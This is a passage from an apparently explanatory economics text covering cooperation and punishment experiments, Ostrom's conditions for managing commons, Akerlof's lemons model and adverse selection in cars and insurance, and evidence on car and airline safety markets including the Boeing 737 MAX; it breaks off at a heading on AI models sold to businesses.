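Punishment can stop contributions from declining. In experiments that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, players saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. Groups that stayed together ended up giving nearly everything, while without punishment contributions drifted towards zero. But punishment costs both sides money, and over ten rounds it can leave groups poorer than if they had just free ridden. Gächter and two colleagues found that it left groups better off over 50 rounds, by which time the threat alone was mostly enough to keep contributions up. Punishment can also fail when it is aimed at the wrong people. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter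 ran the game in 16 cities, players in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, often punished the generous, and contributions rose little or not at all.

Talking helps people cooperate even when nobody can enforce a promise. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported experiments with a shared resource that players could overuse. Groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the possible gain, and groups that could talk before every round earned nearly three quarters. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned about nine tenths, even after paying for the fines. But when the experimenters imposed fines on groups that couldn't talk, those groups ended up worse off than they would have been without fines.

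### Ostrom's conditions and a worldwide good

Ostrom, a political scientist, had already looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. *Governing the Commons* (1990) studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed themselves, some for centuries. The rules that protect these resources are public goods, since everyone benefits from a well-kept fishery, including people who did nothing to maintain it. The fish and water themselves are not quite public goods, because what one person takes is no longer available to others.

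In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots each September for a list of fishing spots, then moved one spot each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The system hardly needed inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice anyone else there.

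From such cases Ostrom drew eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
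- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- In large systems, small groups run their own part within a larger organisation.

Ostrom drew these patterns from cases she selected, not from an experiment, although a 2010 review of 91 later studies found good support for them. The largest communities had about 15,000 members, so the list may not apply to worldwide goods such as a stable climate, the ozone layer or published research on AI safety.

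Some of the conditions carry over easily to agreements between countries. Governments can negotiate the rules of a treaty together, no higher authority forbids them to organise, and countries can leave the details to their own regions and industries. How easily countries can monitor one another depends on the good. Instruments can detect many gases in the atmosphere from far away, but they can't show whether a laboratory has made an honest effort. Keeping duties in proportion to benefits is harder, since countries have the same reason as the shipowners to understate what they gain.

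Boundaries and penalties are the hardest to apply between countries. The village of Törbel could keep outsiders' cows off its pasture, but nobody can exclude a country from the ozone layer's protection. A village can also fine a member who has to go on living there, while a country can usually refuse to pay or leave the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, got round this by tying the public good to trade, which countries could withhold. Its members agreed not to trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, much as a harbour charges for its light through its docks. Eventually every country joined. The United States also had a reason to act alone, because it had estimated that it would gain from cutting its own use of the chemicals even if others did not follow. In the lighthouse example, if one of the four shipowners had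 a larger fleet and valued another hour at £(20 − g), that owner would pay for ten hours alone, when the efficient amount would be 11.5. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that in such groups the small members tend to exploit the large one. No country has been willing to pay for a stable climate alone, and countries that do little to cut their emissions have mostly kept their access to trade.

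## Used cars and hidden quality

The owner of a used car has driven it for years, while a buyer may have seen it for only ten minutes, so the owner knows much more about its quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), showed that this difference in knowledge can stop trade altogether, even if every sale would leave both sides better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information when it explained why Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz had won that year's Nobel prize in economics.

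### A market with no sales

In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. If one unit of quality is worth $1,000 to owners, they value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should be sold. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so selling it creates a gain of $500.

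Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the range. At a price of $1,600, anyone whose car is worth more than that to them keeps it. The cars on offer are worth between nothing and $1,600 to their owners, or $800 on average. They are worth $1,200 on average to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,600. The same thing happens at any price p, because the cars on offer are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers.

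Sellers with unsold stock normally cut their prices. In the $60 market, a cut from $70 brought in buyers and sent away sellers until the two sides matched. With used cars, a price cut also lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, because the owners of the best cars withdraw.

| Price | Average value to owners of the cars on offer | Average value to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | $800 | $1,200 |
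| $1,200 | $600 | $900 |
| $900 | $450 | $675 |

After each price cut, buyers are willing to pay less than the new price, until no cars are left for sale. Raising the price doesn't help. At $2,000 every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. Economists call this adverse selection, because hidden quality drives sellers of better cars out of the market.

If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, all the cars would sell. An owner who knew only the range would accept anything above $1,000, and a buyer would pay up to $1,500. As Arrow argued about life insurance, the trouble comes from one side knowing more. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated customers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

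The complete collapse depends on the numbers. If the worst car were worth $500 to its owner instead of nothing, the price would settle at $1,500 and two thirds of the cars would sell. Trade also survives if some people have to sell for reasons unrelated to the car. Suppose a random fifth of owners need cash and will take any price. The price is then $1,000, and 60% of the cars sell, including all of those owners' cars and half of everyone else's. An owner who needs cash still gets only $1,000 for a $2,000 car.

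### Inspections, warranties and reputations

Sellers of good cars have a reason to prove their quality. Suppose an honest mechanic can certify any car's quality for $150, and competing buyers pay what a certified car is worth to them. An owner who values a car at $1,000 can sell it for $1,500 and gain $350 after the fee. An owner who values a car at $300 gains nothing, since the buyer's extra $150 only covers the fee. The 85% of cars that their owners value above $300 therefore sell, and the gain from trade is $361 per car out of a possible $500.

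If sellers can prove quality for free, even those with worse cars have to do so. Once the owner of the best car shows a certificate, buyers expect less of the cars without one, so the owner of the second-best car shows one too, and so on down the range. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. Full disclosure may explain why people buy cars on eBay without seeing them in person. Lewis (2009) argues in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure* that a seller who posts photographs and a detailed description commits to delivering the car shown, which protects the buyer.

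Certifying a used car often costs more than the mechanic's fee. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, asked why an auction house for dealers didn't inspect the cars it sold. Dealers would have had to bring each car in days early and might have missed a retail sale. The auction house would also have had trouble charging for inspections, since dealers could read the certificate and then do the deal in the car park, as some already did after finding each other at the auction. Traders can therefore free ride on information about quality, as ships can on a lighthouse.

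A warranty can show that a car is good without an inspection. If a year's warranty would cost the seller $100 in repairs on a good car and $900 on a lemon, and buyers pay $500 more for a car that has one, only the owner of the good car gains by offering it. This is why enforced warranties worked so well in the laboratory markets for Supers and Regulars. But warranties move the risk of breakdowns to the seller and give the buyer less reason to drive carefully. They are also worthless if the seller has disappeared or has no money when the engine fails.

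Reputation protects buyers when sellers expect to sell again. Customers can punish a chain or a brand by staying away, but somebody who sells one car every eight years has little reputation to lose. Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants were usually on highways between cities. Their hamburgers were better than average, and a passing motorist couldn't know which local place was better still. Akerlof also warned that institutions like chains and brands concentrate power. In India, where outside investors risked being cheated, a few trusted "managing agencies" controlled about two thirds of the assets of public companies.

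### Signals and insurance policies

In 1973 Spence explained how people can reveal hidden quality by doing something that would cost a worse candidate more. Suppose half of all job applicants would produce $80,000 a year and half would produce $40,000, and employers can't tell them apart. A difficult course teaches nothing useful, but passing it costs the more able applicants $20,000 in effort and fees and the less able $50,000. If employers pay $80,000 to people who have passed and $40,000 to everyone else, the more able take the course and keep $60,000. The less able would keep only $30,000, so they skip it and earn $40,000. Employers are then right to expect more from people who have passed, and nobody has a reason to change what they do.

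The signal works, but in this example it is pure waste. Without the course, employers would pay everyone the average of $60,000. With it, able workers are no better off and less able workers each lose $20,000. Able applicants still take the course because employers would offer them only $40,000 if they skipped it. Real education, unlike this course, also teaches people things, and a signal can be well worth its cost if there would otherwise be no trade, as in Akerlof's market.

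In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz studied insurance, where the customers have the private information. Suppose everyone has $20,000 and could lose $10,000 of it. Half the customers face a 10% chance of the loss and half a 30% chance, and insurers can't tell which is which. An insurer that sells full cover to everyone must charge $2,000 each to break even. A rival can then offer a smaller, cheaper policy that only low-risk customers want, because high-risk customers are less willing to give up cover. The first insurer is left with the high-risk customers and loses money.

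Insurers that compete in this way end up sorting customers by the policies they choose. Under a standard assumption about how people feel about risk (logarithmic utility), high-risk customers pay $3,000 for full cover, while low-risk customers pay about $210 for only $2,100 of cover. Low-risk customers would pay the $1,000 it would cost to cover them fully, but insurers can't afford to offer them a larger policy at the same rate because high-risk customers would buy it too. High-risk customers gain nothing from this limit on low-risk customers' cover, since they still pay the full cost of their own risk.

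Sometimes no set of policies lasts. If only one customer in 20 is high-risk, an insurer could sell everyone full cover for $1,100, and both groups would prefer that to the sorted policies. But a rival could then sell $8,000 of cover for $850, which would attract only the low-risk customers and make a profit. The first insurer would be left with the high-risk customers, who each pay $1,100 but cost $3,000. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, argue that one of the main losses from adverse selection comes from insurers distorting their policies to attract healthier customers.

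### Evidence from used vehicles

Eric Bond ran the first direct test of Akerlof's model in 1982, with data on pickup trucks. If people keep good trucks and sell bad ones, trucks that changed hands should need more repairs than trucks of the same age that didn't. Bond found no such difference. His later work found signs of adverse selection only in older vehicles, as did a 1986 study by James Lacko that compared cars bought from friends or relatives with cars bought through newspaper advertisements.

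Genesove compared dealers with different reasons for selling at a wholesale auction, where bidders had about a minute and a half with each car and could not drive it. Dealers who also sell new cars receive many older cars in part exchange that they don't want on their lots, so they send both good and bad ones to auction. Dealers who sell only used cars keep more of what they receive, so bidders have more reason to wonder why they are selling. In a survey, new-car dealers said they sold other dealers 55% of the 1984 models they took in, compared with 28% for used-car dealers.

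At the auction in 1989, bidders paid 17% more, or about $400, for a 1984 car they knew came from a new-car dealer. They paid no significant premium for 1985 cars, although the two groups' selling habits differed for those too. Without adverse selection, a combined result at least this strong would still have occurred about 11% of the time. Genesove called the evidence weak. In *The Market for Used Cars*, Emons and Sheldon tested the lemons model on cars registered in a Swiss canton and confirmed it, but concluded that the problem was not widespread.

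Weak evidence of adverse selection at an auction may mean that the remedies for it work. In *Intermediaries and Product Quality in Used Car Markets*, Biglaiser, Li and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most important of these, the professional dealer. They compared dealers' and private sellers' prices for cars of the same model, age and mileage, using more than five million sales in Virginia. The dealers' premium peaked at $3,500 to $4,000 for six-year-old cars, and dealers charged about twice as much as private sellers for ten-year-old ones. In Pennsylvania, 2.13% of people who bought from a private seller resold the car within three months, compared with 0.52% of those who bought from a dealer.

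These figures suggest that dealers sell better cars, but hidden information may not be the reason. Dealers might instead match good cars with the buyers who most want them, while some private buyers end up with a car that doesn't suit them and resell it. If so, cars that people resell quickly should be better than average. Biglaiser and colleagues found that people tended to resell them for less than they had paid, which fits buyers getting rid of lemons. They concluded that hidden information explained more of the pattern than matching did, though matching may matter more for older cars, whose faults are easier to see.

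A later study with three of the same researchers, *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* (Li, Murry and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. It models the market for midsize cars around Columbus, Ohio, assuming that everyone can see a car's quality. Dealers in the model still choose better cars, because they have limited space and good cars earn more per parking place. Li and colleagues estimate that franchised dealers and the CarMax chain find buyers three to six times as efficiently as private sellers, and take 20% to 50% more of the gain from each sale. Even so, cutting all dealers' capacity by 10% would leave the average buyer $1,432 worse off, because more people would have to search among private sellers.

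The best estimate of what hidden quality costs comes from Denmark, where official registers link every car to its owner's income and wealth. In *Durables and lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate that an owner who sells after one year loses 12% of the original price because buyers suspect a lemon, on top of 19% from ordinary depreciation. The penalty falls to 6% after two years and almost disappears after eight or nine, according to the team's summary, *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?* (2026). The estimate relies on a model of how long people keep their cars, because nobody measured the cars' hidden faults.

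The Danish market survives for the same reason as the market in which a fifth of owners have to sell. People who lose income sell good cars as well as bad ones, which raises the average quality on offer. The penalty therefore shrinks when incomes become less secure. When incomes are secure, it discourages people from replacing their cars and makes a car a poor source of emergency cash. It also helps owners of lemons, who get the same price as everyone else. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, by Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri, similarly shows in theory that the used market never shuts down if the model includes people who want to trade up to a new car.

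### The generous health plan at Harvard

Insurance gives clearer evidence of markets unravelling. Suppose five people expect medical bills of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and each would pay up to $1,500 more than their expected bills to be insured. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge the average of $6,000, which is more than the two healthiest will pay. Once they leave, the average rises to $8,000, so the third person leaves too. The last two stay and pay $9,000 each. The other three are uninsured, although each would have paid more than the expected cost of covering them.

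Akerlof used this mechanism to explain why older Americans struggled to buy health insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. He considered this problem a major argument for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. If all five people had to join and stay in one scheme at $6,000 each, everyone would be covered. This would increase the total gain, but the healthiest would pay $6,000 for cover worth $3,500 to them.

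Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, studied a case of unravelling at Harvard University. Until 1995 Harvard subsidised its more expensive health plans. It then switched to contributing the same amount whichever plan an employee chose, which raised the price of the most generous plan by more than $500 a year. Healthier employees moved to cheaper plans, the average cost of covering those who stayed went up, and the premium rose again. Within three years the generous plan was gone. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss from adverse selection at 2% to 4% of what the university had been spending on insurance.

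The reform also made insurers compete harder, and Harvard's premiums fell by 5% to 8%. In an earlier version of the paper, Cutler and Reber concluded that this saving outweighed the loss. The published version treats the saving as a transfer from insurers' profits to Harvard, so it doesn't offset the loss to society. Cutler and Reber suggest paying insurers more for employees who are likely to need more care, so that a plan's price reflects its benefits rather than the health of its members. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen developed a way to measure such losses from changes in the price of insurance. They found adverse selection at another employer, but it caused only a small loss.

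### Why hidden information makes inefficiency the usual case

Akerlof, Spence, and Rothschild and Stiglitz each studied a particular market. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz proved a broader result, that a competitive equilibrium is generally not efficient when information is imperfect or some markets are missing. They showed that even a government with no more information than the traders could generally find taxes and subsidies that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

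The proof relies on the effect of prices on quality. When a railway drove down a canal's prices, Pigou saw no market failure, because customers gained whatever the canal's owners lost. Those gains and losses no longer cancel out if a price also affects quality. In the car market where a fifth of owners have to sell, an owner who sold a $1,100 car for $1,000 would raise the average quality on offer, which would slightly raise what buyers will pay every other seller. Nobody pays the owner for this benefit, which is an externality that works through the price, so the owner keeps the car.

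Suppose the government pays $124 to everyone who sells a car in that market, and taxes every car owner $84 to fund it. Each seller now receives $1,200, of which the buyer pays $1,076. Sales rise from 60% of the cars to 68%, and the average owner's gain rises from $200 to $244 after tax. Someone who keeps a good car loses the $84, but before learning how good their own car was, every owner would expect to gain. The government only has to count sales, so it doesn't need to inspect any cars.

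The government does have to know a lot about the market, however. Calculating the $124 subsidy required knowing the range of quality, the share of owners who have to sell, and how much more buyers value a car than its owner does. If buyers valued cars less than their owners, the subsidy would encourage sales that should not happen, but an official would see much the same thing either way, a low price and few good cars on offer. Two friends could also sell one car back and forth to collect the subsidy. The theorem proves that a helpful policy generally exists, not that an actual government would find it and carry it out well. Demsetz's warning about comparing real markets with ideal remedies therefore still applies.

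A government has a clearer advantage when the remedy requires little knowledge of individuals. Compulsory insurance keeps healthy people insured even if no one knows who they are, and a court can enforce a warranty without knowing how many cars are lemons.

Greenwald and Stiglitz's result means that an economist can no longer assume a market with hidden information is efficient and ask critics to prove otherwise. But the theorem doesn't measure the loss, and it applies equally to a car market that loses a few per cent and to one that disappears. It can't show that the failures economists have studied since Coase matter more in practice than the gains from trade that supply and demand describes. Large numbers of cars still sell in the Danish market despite hidden faults, while Harvard's generous plan was gone within three years. Whether hidden quality does serious damage in a market for safety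 depends on how soon buyers find out what they bought and what action they can then take against the seller.

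## Cars and airliners: safety that buyers pay for, and safety that protects strangers

Few car owners ever have a serious crash, so most never learn how well their own car would protect them. But they do hear about other people's crashes, and a carmaker known for dangerous cars could lose sales for years. Economists who expect markets to supply safety therefore predict that buyers will pay more for protection they believe works, and that customers and shareholders will punish a firm whose products prove dangerous. Researchers have tested both predictions on cars and airliners.

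### Airbags

Early airbags sold badly. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that General Motors sold barely 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. Ford offered a driver's airbag on two cheaper models in 1986, for $815, and by February 1987 had sold 749 of them. Then the news media began reporting on drivers whom airbags had saved. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one was wearing a seat belt. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. That year 27% of new cars had a driver's airbag, and by 1994 airbags were in 91% of car models.

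Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media. They judged that the market had generally worked efficiently and questioned whether safety regulation adds much.

Used-car prices show how much buyers would pay for safety. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) compared cars of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added airbags. Driver's airbags prevented about 20 deaths a year for every million vehicles. In 1991, an airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to a car's price, in 2010 dollars. Over ten years, airbags prevent about 200 deaths per million vehicles, so someone who pays $2,000 for one is acting as if preventing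 a death were worth $10 million. The paper's estimate for the median buyer is $7 million to $13 million, at least as high as most earlier estimates. On this evidence, typical buyers did not undervalue their own safety.

Other buyers placed little value on airbags, or would have paid to avoid them. As airbags became common, their price premium fell, and it turned negative in the early 2000s, probably because some people distrusted the technology. They had some reason to, since passenger airbags were killing children in low-speed crashes. Deaths caused by airbags reached 53 in 1997 before falling to 6 in 2002. Regulation contributed to these deaths, because the federal crash test required airbags forceful enough to protect an adult without a seat belt.

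Albaum objected that Mannering and Winston had ignored what regulation did before demand took off. A 1984 rule required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, and it took full effect with the 1990 models. Albaum argues that the airbag industry would probably have died in the early 1980s without government support. Chrysler also said that regulation was the main reason it adopted airbags across its range. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags and does not claim to be neutral, but the sequence of events supports the objection.

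Once people had seen airbags work, however, demand spread them even where the law didn't require them. No law required European carmakers to fit airbags, but 40% to 50% of their new cars were expected to have them by 1995. Side airbags weren't required in America either, but about a third of new vehicles there had them by the end of 2002. This history is therefore better evidence that demand can spread safety devices than that it can get them developed.

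### Crash-test ratings and recalls

Crash tests could help buyers learn about safety sooner. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has published crash-test results since 1979. *Government Failure* (Brookings, 2006), a survey by the economist Clifford Winston that is sceptical of most regulation, describes a 1992 study by George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly. They argued that buyers paid little attention to the results and relied on other sources, such as trade publications. They also found that the results predicted real-world safety poorly.

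NHTSA's own analysis was more favourable. Charles Kahane found in 1994 that when two cars of similar weight collided head-on, the belted driver of the car with the better test score was 20% to 25% less likely to die. The result doesn't show what would happen in a collision with a vehicle twice as heavy, because a car that runs into a fixed barrier in a test has to absorb only its own momentum. Ratings can also make cars safer without many buyers reading them, if manufacturers compete for the top score, and a study of buyers would not detect that effect.

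A recall makes a defect public. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) measured how far share prices fell, relative to the rest of the market, around recalls of drugs and cars. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, about twelve times as much by one later estimate. If so, a company has a strong reason to prevent defects even when the law makes it pay only for repairs.

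The result for cars has not held up well. In 1988, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. *The Rationale for Regulation* also expressed doubt that shareholders' losses deter carmakers. Recalls were routine in that period, and NHTSA was involved in recalling more than 99 million vehicles between 1966 and 1982. In *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan studied 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices, in good markets or bad.

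Recalls may still cost carmakers money despite these null results. If a company is worth $50 billion and a recall costs it $50 million, its shares should fall by 0.1%, which is far less than they move on an ordinary day. But if the stock market heavily punished unsafe carmakers, studies of this size should be able to detect the effect.

### Airlines after a crash

An airline crash is much more visible than a recall, and passengers can switch airlines for their next trip. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared each airline's traffic after an accident with an estimate of its normal traffic. They found little or no loss of demand before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, and weak signs of a loss after deregulation. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the temporary loss at about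 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

Shareholders lost only $4.5 million on average, or about $9 million in 2010 dollars. If a crash kills 100 people and we value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range for the median car buyer, the loss of life comes to $700 million. The shareholders' loss is little more than 1% of that.

That comparison understates an airline's reasons to be careful. Its insurers pay most of the direct costs of an accident, including compensation to families, but they can then raise its premiums. Passengers may also be right not to react much. Crashes are so rare that a single one is weak evidence that an airline is more dangerous than its rivals, especially when the same regulator inspects them all.

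Savage, in a chapter on the economics of airline safety, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. In theory, airlines should offer different levels of safety, as they offer different seats, but passengers would struggle to check whether an airline that charged more for extra maintenance had carried it out.

Aircraft manufacturers seem to lose more from a crash than airlines do. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer's value fell by an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Chalk concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss, so customers must have caused part of it. Those customers are airlines, which have their own engineers and pilots and order aircraft by the dozen, so they ought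 to be much better than passengers at spotting a dangerous design.

### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manuals

Airlines could not do this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

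A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the aircraft and published its findings in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. That year, a senior Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS.

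Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilots' training short. Airlines wanted crews who flew older 737s to move to the new one without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. Competition for customers therefore rewarded Boeing for presenting MCAS as a minor feature. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

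That crash happened on 29 October 2018, when a Lion Air flight from Jakarta came down in the sea and killed 189 people. Many pilots learned only afterwards that MCAS existed. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Investors seemed unconcerned, as Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019. Nine days later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months.

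In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. About $8 billion of that was compensation for airlines, and most of the rest was extra production costs. In 2021 it reached a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Justice Department, which included $500 million for the families of the dead. At $7 million to $13 million per life, the 346 deaths come to between $2.4 billion and $4.5 billion, so Boeing paid several times the harm by that measure.

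In the simple model of safety spending, a firm that expects to bear all the harm spends the efficient amount, provided it estimates that harm correctly. Boeing had assumed, and told the FAA, that pilots would deal with a false activation within seconds, so the expected cost of relying on a single sensor looked small. Boeing's eventual bill also depended on regulators, because airlines could claim little compensation for aircraft they were still flying. After the first crash, the FAA left the aircraft in service, and the market imposed no lasting penalty.

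### Heavy cars

The victims in those aircraft had bought tickets, but when two cars collide, a feature that one buyer paid extra for may kill the other buyer. A heavier car protects the people inside it because it slows down less abruptly when it hits something lighter. The lighter car slows down more abruptly, so its occupants are more likely to die.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated the size of this externality from police reports of 4.8 million collisions in eight states. They compared cars of the same weight struck by vehicles of different weights. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40% to 50%, depending on the method. About 19 in every 10,000 collisions killed someone, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. An increase of 47%, the figure in their 2011 working paper, would raise that to 28. They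 found signs that the risk was higher still when the striking vehicle was a pickup, an SUV or a minivan.

Drivers can end up in an arms race over car weight. Suppose a heavier car costs $2,000 more, gives its owner protection worth $3,000 and adds $4,000 of danger for the other driver. Each driver gains $1,000 by buying the heavier car, whatever the other driver does. If both buy it, each is $3,000 worse off than if both had kept light cars. Better information about crash safety wouldn't help, and might make things worse by showing more buyers the advantage of weight. In 2008, the average American car was about 530 pounds heavier than it had been 20 years earlier, though buyers also wanted larger cars for their space and power.

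Anderson and Auffhammer put the total external cost of accidents at $136 billion a year, equal to a tax of $0.97 on every gallon of petrol. They found that a petrol tax and a mileage tax that rises with a vehicle's weight would charge most vehicles similar amounts. That is less true now that many of the heaviest cars are electric. Their batteries add hundreds of pounds, but they burn no petrol, so their drivers would not pay a petrol tax.

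### Tall bonnets

For pedestrians, the shape of a vehicle matters more than its weight, since even a small car is many times heavier than a person. A low bonnet hits an adult in the legs, but a tall one hits the chest or head. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) matched American crash records with vehicle dimensions. Controlling for the circumstances of each crash, it found that a front end 10 centimetres taller was associated with a 22% higher risk that the pedestrian died. Streetsblog USA (2024) gives the average risk in these crashes as 9.1%, so an extra 10 centimetres would raise it to about 11%.

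Two studies by IIHS researchers link taller vehicle fronts to greater danger for pedestrians. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, measured the fronts of 2,958 vehicle models from photographs and matched them with 17,897 crashes in seven states. Vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with low, sloping fronts. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* describes a smaller study, of 202 crashes, which found that a tall front makes each increase in speed more dangerous. Neither study was an experiment, and pickup drivers may differ from other drivers in ways that crash records miss, but the results agree with what engineers would expect from where a tall front hits the body.

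Tall bonnets explain only part of the recent rise in pedestrian deaths. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (2026) reports that these deaths have risen by 78% since 2009, when there were about 4,100, which means about 3,200 more deaths a year. Tyndall estimates that limiting front-end height to 1.25 metres would save 509 lives a year, and that a limit of about 1.1 metres would save 1,350.

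Pedestrians can't influence which cars other people buy. If a driver is at fault, insurance covers some of the harm, but the careful owner of a tall pickup pays nothing extra for the greater danger it poses to a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly. Safety ratings could include the danger to people outside the car, and Europe's crash-test programme has scored cars on pedestrian protection since the 1990s. But a buyer who only wants a safe car for the family has little reason to care about that score unless it counts towards the overall rating.

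### Do safer cars make drivers less careful?

The economist Sam Peltzman proposed another way that protecting drivers can endanger strangers. Federal rules in the late 1960s required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that the rules encouraged drivers to take more risks by making accidents less harmful to them. He compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules and found no overall reduction, because an increase in pedestrian deaths cancelled out the benefit to people in cars.

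Some offsetting behaviour is plausible, but cancelling the whole benefit would take a very large change in how people drive. Suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 40%. Drivers would have to crash two thirds more often for as many of them to die as before. If they crashed 10% more often, driver deaths would still fall by 34%, but pedestrians would face 10% more crashes without any extra protection.

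Later studies mostly found a smaller offsetting effect than Peltzman did. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research in which the required features substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but concluded that the engineering gains far outweighed it. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on seat-belt use from every American state and found that belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously.

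*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), the main later study on Peltzman's side, tracked 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, so simply comparing drivers with and without them would overstate the devices' benefits. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

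Their evidence on airbags is weaker than it sounds. Airbags do not prevent collisions, so we would expect the number of collisions to stay the same if drivers had not changed their behaviour. Any benefit should appear in the injuries, but only 32 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, far too few to detect a reduction of a fifth. The result for antilock brakes is more informative, because these brakes should prevent collisions, though some drivers may have used them wrongly.

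In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to do it again. He also says that critics accept the basic theory, that better-protected drivers take more risks, and dispute only how large this response is. The evidence suggests that it is usually much too small to cancel the benefit of a seat belt for people inside the car. But pedestrians and cyclists get no benefit from the belt, so even a small response is a net loss for them.

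## AI models sold to businesses: safety as a hidden quality

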